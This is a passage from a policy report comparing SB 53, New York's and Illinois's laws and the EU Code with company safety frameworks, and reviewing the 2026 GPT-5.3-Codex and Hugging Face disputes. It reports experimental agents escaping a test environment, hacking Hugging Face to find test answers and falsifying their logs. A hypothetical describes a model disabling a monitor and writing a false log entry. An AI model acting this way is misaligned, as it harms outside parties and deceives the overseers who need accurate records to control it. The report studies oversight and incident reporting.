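New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly copy SB 53, but both require companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than SB 53's 15 days. The 72 hours can start once a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so its staff cannot wait until they finish investigating to report it.

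New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the bill that put the RAISE Act into its final form, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator, funded by large developers, that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. The office could matter more than the larger fine because, if developers keep submitting vague frameworks, it could tighten the rules without waiting for a new law. But the bill has no whistleblower section.

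Illinois protects covered employees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* postpones the framework duty until January 2028, when yearly independent audits also begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), calls the result a patchwork. One framework could probably serve all three states, but the shortest deadline will determine how quickly a safety team has to investigate an incident.

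### One model from training to release

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has signed the Code and plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and release it in California and the EU. The table shows how SB 53 and the Code would apply to that model.

| Stage | Legal duty | Staff who do the work | What regulators see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Notify the Commission and prepare a framework that covers the model | Risk specialists and policy staff draft it, executives approve it | The AI Office gets the full framework, California the published version |
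| Training continues | Run quick tests at points the framework sets (Code) | Evaluation engineers | Usually nothing yet, but the AI Office can ask for records later |
| Employees start using the model | Manage the risk of internal use and summarize any assessment of it (SB 53) | Security and monitoring staff | California gets a confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Full testing | Run thorough evaluations and bring in outsiders (Code), run the tests the framework promises (SB 53) | Evaluation engineers and specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other risks | Usually nothing yet |
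| Release decision | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable (Code), follow the framework's review process (SB 53) | The safety lead advises, executives decide | Usually nothing yet |
| Release | Send the Model Report (Code), publish a transparency report (SB 53) | Evaluators and policy staff write both | The AI Office gets results, sample outputs and reasons for the decision, California the published summaries |

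Suppose full testing of a model should take 20 business days. On day 8, a biology specialist suspects the model is close to a dangerous threshold. The executives want to release it on day 10.

In Europe, the company would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable, including its margin for error, and describe the resources the evaluators had. An early release after an unresolved warning would look bad in that report. In California, whether the company broke the law depends on what its framework promised. If it promised 20 days of testing, stopping after ten would be a violation. If it promised "sufficient" testing, the attorney general would have to prove that ten days were too few, probably against the testimony of the company's own experts.

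The company can release the model without approval from either regulator. The Model Report is due when the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim one. On day 10, the specialist and colleagues may therefore be the only people outside management who know about the problem. They can cite the laws in arguing their case, and SB 53 lets them contact the attorney general, but the executives still decide whether to release the model.

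Now suppose that the model had already switched off a monitoring tool during internal use and written a false log entry to hide this. One employee may see a software error, while another may see a deceptive attempt to escape oversight that the company must report to California within 15 days. If nobody reads the logs, the 15-day period never starts because the company hasn't discovered the incident.

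### Do the laws need the teams?

It is partly true that safety teams make these laws possible to carry out, but a company can produce the paperwork without much of a team. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a complete sample for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code, and METR does not develop frontier models itself. Any company could adapt something like it in a few weeks.

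To carry out the framework, someone has to build the tests, run them on an unreleased model and work out whether a poor score means that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Governments could hardly do this work at present. SB 53 gives no state agency the power to test a model. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They wrote that the office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier developments.

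The teams also supplied much of the laws' content. In SB 53, the California legislature states that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature says nearly the same. Lawmakers required a document that companies had invented, which resembles the process Edelman described in discrimination law.

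SB 53 sets no minimum, though, for the size or qualifications of a safety team, for testing time or for safety. How strictly it binds a company therefore depends on what the company has promised. Suppose Company A promises four specific tests for every model and runs three. It has broken the law and could owe $1 million. Company B promises "appropriate testing" and runs one test. It has probably broken nothing, even though it tested less than Company A.

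The duty to obey its own framework gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the details that its safety staff would want to include. If the framework is weak, even strict enforcement by the state achieves little. The Code limits this problem for companies that sign it, by requiring up-to-date methods and measurable criteria. But it requires them to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. A company could therefore give the AI Office a demanding framework and publish a vaguer one to comply with California's law.

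The defense of SB 53 is that lawmakers designed it to produce evidence that later laws could use to set a minimum. This is the "trust but verify" approach of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the legislature cites in its reasons for the law. Companies write their own rules, and others can check what they are doing through published frameworks, incident reports and legally protected whistleblowers. If Company B's framework is vague, anyone can compare it with Company A's and ask why.

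That is a reasonable defense of leaving out a minimum standard, at least for the first few years, but not of the narrow whistleblower rules. If the aim is to gather evidence, protecting the product engineer as well as the biology evaluator would bring in more. The Code's drafters saw a similar gap in Europe and recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. The AI Office now has an online tool for them, and Kodama and Chen say EU law has protected employees with European contracts from retaliation since August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco would presumably still have to rely on California law.

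The evidence may also be hard to interpret. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish information each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymous, combined form. If one developer has 30 people looking for incidents and reports five, while another has two people and reports none, the second may have safer models or may have missed some incidents. A statewide total of five would not show which was true, or how much effort each company had put into looking.

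## Comparisons of company practice with legal requirements

How much SB 53 requires of companies depends on what they put in their frameworks. Researchers have compared companies' policies with one another, with risk management in older industries and with earlier promises to the White House.

### What companies had already promised

Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, two years before California required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examines the twelve policies that existed by December 2025 and notes which of nine elements each one contains.

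| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

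This comparison gives a company the same credit whether it addresses a requirement in one sentence or ten pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that policies with similar outlines differ in how often companies test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether they would delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause development.

Most of these elements have a counterpart in SB 53 or the Code. The main exception is halting development. Eight companies had stated conditions for doing so, but SB 53 has no rule about when a company must stop.

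### From a company threshold to a legal one

The wording of the capability threshold changed between company policy and law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these documents. Its version 2.2 sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and requires a higher standard of safeguards for any model that reaches it.

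Measure 4.1 of the Code lets a company choose which weapon and user its risk levels describe, but the levels must be measurable and include one the model has not reached. A company whose model has reached every level must therefore define a new one, which makes its staff plan for abilities the model lacks.

SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company could probably satisfy this with a threshold of "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to an attacker, without explaining how much help counts as meaningful. In Europe, the AI Office could ask how the company measures uplift.

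METR's sample framework suggests possible definitions of a measurable level. For cyberattacks, it proposes the point at which a model succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. For biology, it relies on earlier decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had each concluded, as a precaution, that one of their models might have reached a dangerous level. The framework presumes that any model with similar test scores has reached that level too. The Code does not prescribe either definition, but the biology example shows how safety teams can give a specific meaning to a legal term such as "measurable".

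Adopting the law's vocabulary can also make a company's policy vaguer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of companies' policies, gives an example from xAI. In December 2025, xAI's policy allowed release if a model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. By June 2026, the company had replaced this threshold with a statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk. The new statement uses the Code's term "systemic risk" but gives no number. xAI may still give the AI Office a number in confidence.

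### Scores against standards from other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and were grouped under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The scale ran from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than commitments such as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

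Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18, and the Canadian company Cohere came last at 8. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54, so most could have committed to far more by adopting provisions that other companies had already written. The gap between the combined best provisions and the median was widest in governance, at 75 percent against 20. In risk analysis, the best provisions together reached only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

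The governance scores are the most relevant to safety teams because they cover who can challenge executives. OpenAI scored 90 percent for having a Safety Advisory Group but 50 percent for the group's ability to challenge management, because leaders can decide without it. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators write reports without interference.

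The Code's model structure includes a separate risk executive and internal audit. Few AI companies had promised anything like this in their published commitments, although banks and nuclear operators have long had similar arrangements.

SB 53 also requires every large developer to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting problems. Anthropic's policy already let staff anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, and promised a way to take complaints about that executive to the board. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 percent on this criterion, and Microsoft and xAI each scored 75 percent. OpenAI scored 25 percent and most of the others scored 10 percent or less, so for most companies the requirement was a new obligation.

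These scores measure how close each company comes to an ideal the researchers chose, so Anthropic's 34 percent does not mean it meets a third of its legal duties. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives them 5 and 20. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

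### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, sixteen companies signed an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

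Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 percent. The average is somewhat inflated because four indicators concern labeling AI-generated audio and images, and companies that make neither got those points automatically. Without those indicators, the average falls to about 47 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

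One commitment was to empower "trust and safety" teams, which mainly deal with misuse of a company's products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had enough resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, did so. OpenAI ranked first overall without this point, while Inflection scored 37 percent overall. A company can therefore publish a lot about its models while disclosing little about the resources and authority of the people who check them.

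Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence. But only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. Security is the clearest example, since companies have good reason not to describe their defenses. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies broke them. SB 53's publication requirements partly address this problem.

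The researchers also did not score the companies before they signed the commitments. OpenAI may have done much of this work anyway, in which case the commitments changed little.

### Revisions before and after SB 53

Zhu comes closest to comparing policies before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The study follows 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and records whether each one became stronger, became weaker or disappeared. It also checks whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's announcement or list of changes.

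Companies weakened, moved or removed a commitment in 75 percent of the 306 cases where they materially changed an existing one. They also added 173 new commitments. With those included, those three kinds of change made up about 48 percent of all changes.

Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments but weakened the rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta announced that change, but readers often have to find such changes themselves. Eight revisions came with some explanation, yet for 64 percent of the changes in them, the company either did not mention the change or mentioned only its general subject. The figure was 70 percent for weakenings and 52 percent for strengthenings. xAI explained none of its four revisions.

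Companies did not clearly announce 60 percent of the changes in the three explained revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent in the five after. Across all twelve revisions, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78 percent before that date to 72 percent after. Neither difference is much evidence of SB 53's effect, because the samples are tiny and Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later group. SB 53 also requires a company only to justify material changes to its framework, not to list every commitment it altered. Zhu recommends requiring such a list, which a company could provide by publishing a marked-up copy.

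The coding also has weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. The models agreed well on what had changed but less well on whether the company had properly announced it, so the count of weakenings is more reliable than the 64 percent figure.

Individual revisions are more informative than the averages. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its policy every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least once every twelve months, explaining in its list of changes that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the Code both require a yearly review. This is direct evidence that a mandate displaced a stricter voluntary practice, although the loss is small.

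Anthropic's revision of the same month matters more. The company dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argued that some risks need action by the whole industry. If that is right, even a company with a strong safety team cannot keep some promises unless its rivals have to keep them too, which SB 53 does not ensure.

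Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, much as OpenAI has a separate document for SB 53. Zhu found that some commitments to audit security had moved there from Anthropic's main policy and become less specific. The main policy had described sample-based audits and tests by well-known outside experts, while in the framework Anthropic promises regular testing and independent review. With two documents, a company can put its more ambitious promises in the one that regulators are less likely to enforce.

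The laws seem to have led companies to write fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated such frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and that some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

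### Why the policies and the laws overlap

Legal requirements may overlap with company practice because companies tried these practices first. By the time legislators acted, several developers had written thresholds and run tests against them, so it was hard to claim that this was impossible. That experience shows that companies can do the work with a burden they accept, but not that a threshold would prevent a catastrophe.

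A less flattering explanation is that legislators required only what companies already did. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch". In its findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting but did not complain that the safeguards were too weak. However, Newsom had vetoed the more demanding SB 1047, so legislators may have kept SB 53 narrow to avoid another veto, regardless of what companies were doing.

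The answer differs from one provision to another.

| Topic | Company policies in late 2025 | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Nine of 12 had them, few with numbers | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached | The company describes its own |
| Halting development | Eight of 12 gave conditions | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No direct rule |
| Separate risk executive | Only Anthropic described a similar role in detail | Part of the model structure | The company describes its governance |
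| Anonymous reporting of problems | Four of 12 scored well | An example of a healthy risk culture | Required at large developers |

SB 53's requirements for testing and release decisions mostly match existing company practice and are sometimes weaker. Its reporting channel and the Code's governance measures go beyond what most companies had. These additions are the most likely to complement a safety team, because a team can write a better threshold on its own but cannot make itself independent of the executives it advises.

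It is also unclear whether company practice or the prospect of regulation came first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies. Some may have agreed partly because they expected regulation. If so, the "voluntary" practice that legislators later copied was itself a response to the threat of a law, and the overlap is weak evidence of what safety teams would have achieved without that threat.

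### Whether staff follow the documents

None of these comparisons can show whether employees follow their company's policies. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with careful staff and a short policy may score below one with a detailed policy that nobody follows. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and risks), although it had committed to sharing its test results. Finding such gaps more generally would require internal records, such as test logs, the dates executives received the results, and the warnings they rejected.

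Legal penalties make companies' safety frameworks even harder to interpret. Suppose a company promised ten tests in 2025 but ran six. In 2026, when breaking its framework can lead to a fine, it promises six and runs all six. A comparison of the two versions would show a weaker commitment, even though the company tests as much as before and now does what it promised. The two documents would look the same if the company had run all ten tests in 2025 and then cut back to six.

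## Disputed cases under the new rules

Published frameworks rarely show who decided that a safeguard was unnecessary, or what staff knew before something went wrong. Two disputes in 2026 made some of this information public, one over OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February and the other over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models in July.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

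SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore treating it as able to help someone cause serious harm by hacking.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework requires. Those safeguards are for cases where the model itself misbehaves, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI disputes the claim. Releasing the model without them could violate SB 53, though a year earlier it would only have broken a company promise.

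OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, it said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its in-house experts.

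Anyone can check the claim about wording by reading the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read it and saw no ambiguity. He was not neutral, since Encode had sponsored SB 53. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and SB 53 allowed it to fix the wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

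The claim about autonomy is much harder to check. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reason to doubt the claim, although a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level a company considers dangerous.

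Suppose the safety team saw a 30 percent chance that the model had this kind of autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed the safeguards regardless, because the high cyber rating alone triggers them. On OpenAI's reading, it needed them if the team had to be 95 percent sure that the ability was absent, but not if the team only had to think the ability was unlikely. SB 53 sets no level of certainty, so the company's own experts largely decide what the law requires of it.

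Late amendments to the bill also helped companies in OpenAI's position. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably read its framework the way it says it did, it has a defense against the charge of misleading the public, though it may still have failed to follow the framework.

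In February, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of enforcement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta may have investigated privately and found no violation, or he may never have investigated. Either way, other companies still do not know whether a developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favor when it releases a model.

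### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models on cybersecurity problems in what was meant to be a closed environment. The models ran as agents, which pursue a goal without step-by-step human direction. Hundreds of them (about 700, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local) reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test.

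Bonta later sued OpenAI over the attack. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it days afterward, but it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen some signs of trouble, and two employees had told executives that monitoring was inadequate. SB 53 did not require anyone to pass that warning on to the state, but Braithwaite's reporting duty would have.

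Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments with models. Developers can have a good reason to do this, because evaluators can miss a model's abilities if it refuses their requests. But testing a model without safeguards makes secure test environments and constant monitoring more important, and Bonta says OpenAI had neither.

### Why the state did not require a report

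At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the attack with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | What happened at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, leading to death or injury | No known theft of weights and no known injuries |
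| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | No known harm near the law's scale of 50 people or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, leading to death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents falsified some of their activity logs, and the increase in risk is open to argument |

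The state's answer is clearest on loss of control, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

Deception is harder to judge. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests that provoke deception does not obviously apply. The remaining question is whether agents that break out, attack another company and falsify their logs show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could argue that they do, because the same behavior in a hospital network or a power grid could kill people, or that they don't, because stealing test answers is a long way from harming 50 people.

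Snow gave the state's view before outside investigators described the falsified logs in late August. The emergency office defended the threshold in a statement to Mission Local, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair concern for an office that has to read the reports, but it does not explain why an incident of this size should fall outside the law.

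The threshold resulted partly from a late compromise. According to the Assembly analysis, amendments made certain kinds of incident reportable only if they "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Under a broader definition, OpenAI might well have had to report the attack even though nobody was injured.

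A reporting duty would have saved little time after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI disclosed that attack in July anyway. The duty could have mattered more in May, when OpenAI agents took over a German website. The public learned of that incident only in September, from Reuters. A report in May or June would have warned the state before the Hugging Face attack, provided that someone at OpenAI had recognized what was happening. SB 53 did not cover either incident, or the cases in which models at Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' systems.

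A broader reporting duty would still have depended on the in-house team, because a company can report only what it has discovered, and OpenAI says it learned of its biggest incident from the victim. Teams and mandates can be complements here, since better monitoring would make a reporting law more useful, and the law could give executives a reason to act on what monitoring finds.

### Wiener's and Newsom's positions

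State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because it would have given the state several ways to get involved. He now says "it turns out we were right" about the risks behind the bill, which critics had dismissed as science fiction.

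Wiener's argument is more convincing for audits than for shutdown. An auditor might have noticed the weak monitoring that two employees had already complained about. Executives who had rejected this advice from their own staff might also have rejected it from an auditor, though a written finding from outside is harder to ignore than an email. But a company can shut down a runaway model only if it knows the model has escaped, and OpenAI says it did not know.

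Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53, "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The reply does not address whether the veto was a mistake. It fits the argument that SB 53 was a first step that would produce evidence for later laws, but SB 53 contributed little of the evidence about this attack. Most of it came from OpenAI, which chose to publish an account, and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access on terms that prevented them from judging how well it had responded.

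In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

OpenAI also changed its position. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it asked the state in late August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The company may have learned from the attack, but it also had an obvious interest in appearing cooperative while several states were considering legal action, and in rules that would bind its competitors.

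### Enforcement under older laws

State attorneys general acted without waiting for new AI legislation. In early August, fifteen of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their letter, which raises possible violations of consumer protection law. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California's Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month.

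Bonta sued on November 16. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the community. The title page does not cite SB 53. Nuisance law does not require 50 casualties, and it applies whatever a company has written in its framework.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that Bonta was singling out the company over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Incidents at Anthropic and Meta support Pusateri's point that the challenge is not unique to OpenAI, but they do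 not show that OpenAI took reasonable care. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The investigation also produced information that SB 53 had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without details, because it could include both minor lapses and serious attacks. Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide those details and answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

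Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI used its in-house experts' judgment to defend itself in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but here the state is using the company's safety policies against it. If the state wins on this point, companies will have more reason to follow the policies their safety teams write, but their lawyers will also have more reason to keep those policies vague.

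### Who can check what companies claim

Checking a company's claims requires both skill and access. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly a problem of skill, since even OpenAI had no reliable test for long-range autonomy. In the Hugging Face case, the state mainly lacked access. Even excellent engineers at the emergency office could not have counted OpenAI's losses of control without the company's records.

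SB 53 deliberately gives companies the leading role. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), an implementation guide from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, and say it relies on companies because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise".

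The disputes of 2026 suggest that companies were trusted before their compliance was verified. OpenAI published a framework and a safety report, which let the Midas Project make a specific accusation within days, but no public body has said whether the accusation was right. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns of serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in company frameworks as an open question. If California had required more detail, OpenAI might have had to say in advance whether a high cyber rating was enough to trigger the safeguards.

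Verification requires experts, and the guide's list of 18 writers and advisers illustrates how hard they may be to keep. By the time the guide appeared, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined Anthropic and Dean Ball had joined OpenAI. Michael Chen had gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Two others had moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

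Cuéllar and Ball's job changes could be a sign of regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the companies it covers. A policy expert who hopes to work at an AI company may hesitate to recommend rules the company would hate. There is no evidence that this happened here. Cuéllar and Ball finished their work on the guide before they changed jobs, and it calls for stronger oversight. We can also infer little about technical staff from their moves, since Cuéllar is a former judge and Ball a policy analyst.

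Company hiring can reduce or increase the number of skilled testers available to regulators, depending on how much it enlarges the field. Suppose 100 people can competently test a frontier model. If companies hire 90, at most ten are left for governments, universities and outside evaluators. But suppose well-paid company jobs and access to unreleased models draw more people into the work, and there are 400 a few years later. Even if companies employ 370 of them, 30 are left, and some of the 370 may later move into government with firsthand knowledge of how companies run their tests.

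Companies probably drain the pool of experts before they add to it, because they can hire someone in a month, while training a new expert takes years. The supply of experts to governments also depends on governments offering jobs that people want. Bonta has said the attorney general's office is "beefing up" its in-house expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. An expert who leaves a company for such a program brings skills the state would otherwise struggle to develop. But former employees may have friends at the company or hope to return, so the state would need rules about which cases they can handle.

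Chen's move shows that some people choose the regulator. One specialist can make a real difference in an office that has few, for example by recognizing that a report about falsified logs needs closer review. But a handful of job changes among the contributors to one publication cannot show which way most experts are moving. To find out, researchers would need to follow safety staff and government evaluators over several years, including those who never write policy reports.

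### How much two cases can establish

Both cases show gaps in SB 53. In one, a company answered an accusation by citing its own experts, and ten months passed without a public ruling. In the other, a developer lost control of hundreds of agents that attacked another company, and the state concluded that the law did not require a report.

These two cases don't show how often such incidents happen. Both involve OpenAI, which publishes more than many of its rivals and so gives critics more to examine. One became public because a watchdog read the documents, and the other because the victim noticed. If SB 53 helped an internal team stop a dangerous release, which is the main benefit one would expect from combining a team with a mandate, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The absence of such successes from the public record is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen.

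They also do not show what OpenAI would have done under a different law. SB 1047 might have led it to improve its monitoring, or only to produce a well-written audit report that executives did not act on. The records Bonta is seeking might help answer this if they show what safety staff recommended before the attack and how executives replied.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom released recommendations that would take much of the decision about safety standards away from companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards that every AI company must follow. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state would collect reports on more kinds of incident and could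 order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

A state baseline might have prevented most of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a rule required safeguards against deception for any model with a high cyber rating, it would not matter what OpenAI had meant by its own framework. If the rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy, however, the state would still face a problem OpenAI has not solved, which is how to measure that autonomy.

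Broader reporting and testing before release are the more useful changes for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 focuses its public disclosures on released models, and a late amendment made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. Independent testing during development would cover experimental models like those that escaped. Emergency shutdown would help less unless companies got better at detecting escapes.

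The proposal also departs from management-based regulation, because California would have to know enough to write a minimum standard. It could start with practices that several companies already follow, as legislators did for SB 53. To require more, it would need experts who can tell when usual practice is inadequate. The four outside advisers on the recommendations were three professors and Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who later worked at the White House.

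Under such a standard, in-house teams would still prepare models for outside testers, investigate incidents and build ways to shut a model down, but they would no longer set the minimum their own company has to meet. A team that wanted 20 days of testing could cite a state rule that executives cannot revise, which would help more in an argument about a release date than a sentence in the company's framework.

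The recommendations are not yet law. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting. The article draws on endorsements collected by Newsom's office, so it doesn't show how much opposition a bill would face. Until the legislature acts, large developers in California will keep writing the frameworks that SB 53 requires them to follow.

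## Audits and outside evaluators working inside companies

Newsom's recommendations would bring independent testers into AI companies by law. Anthropic and OpenAI have already invited a few in. In 2026 both companies let outside researchers examine systems that normally only employees see, and in September their chief executives promised to let evaluators in on a larger scale.

### Three ways to check a safety team

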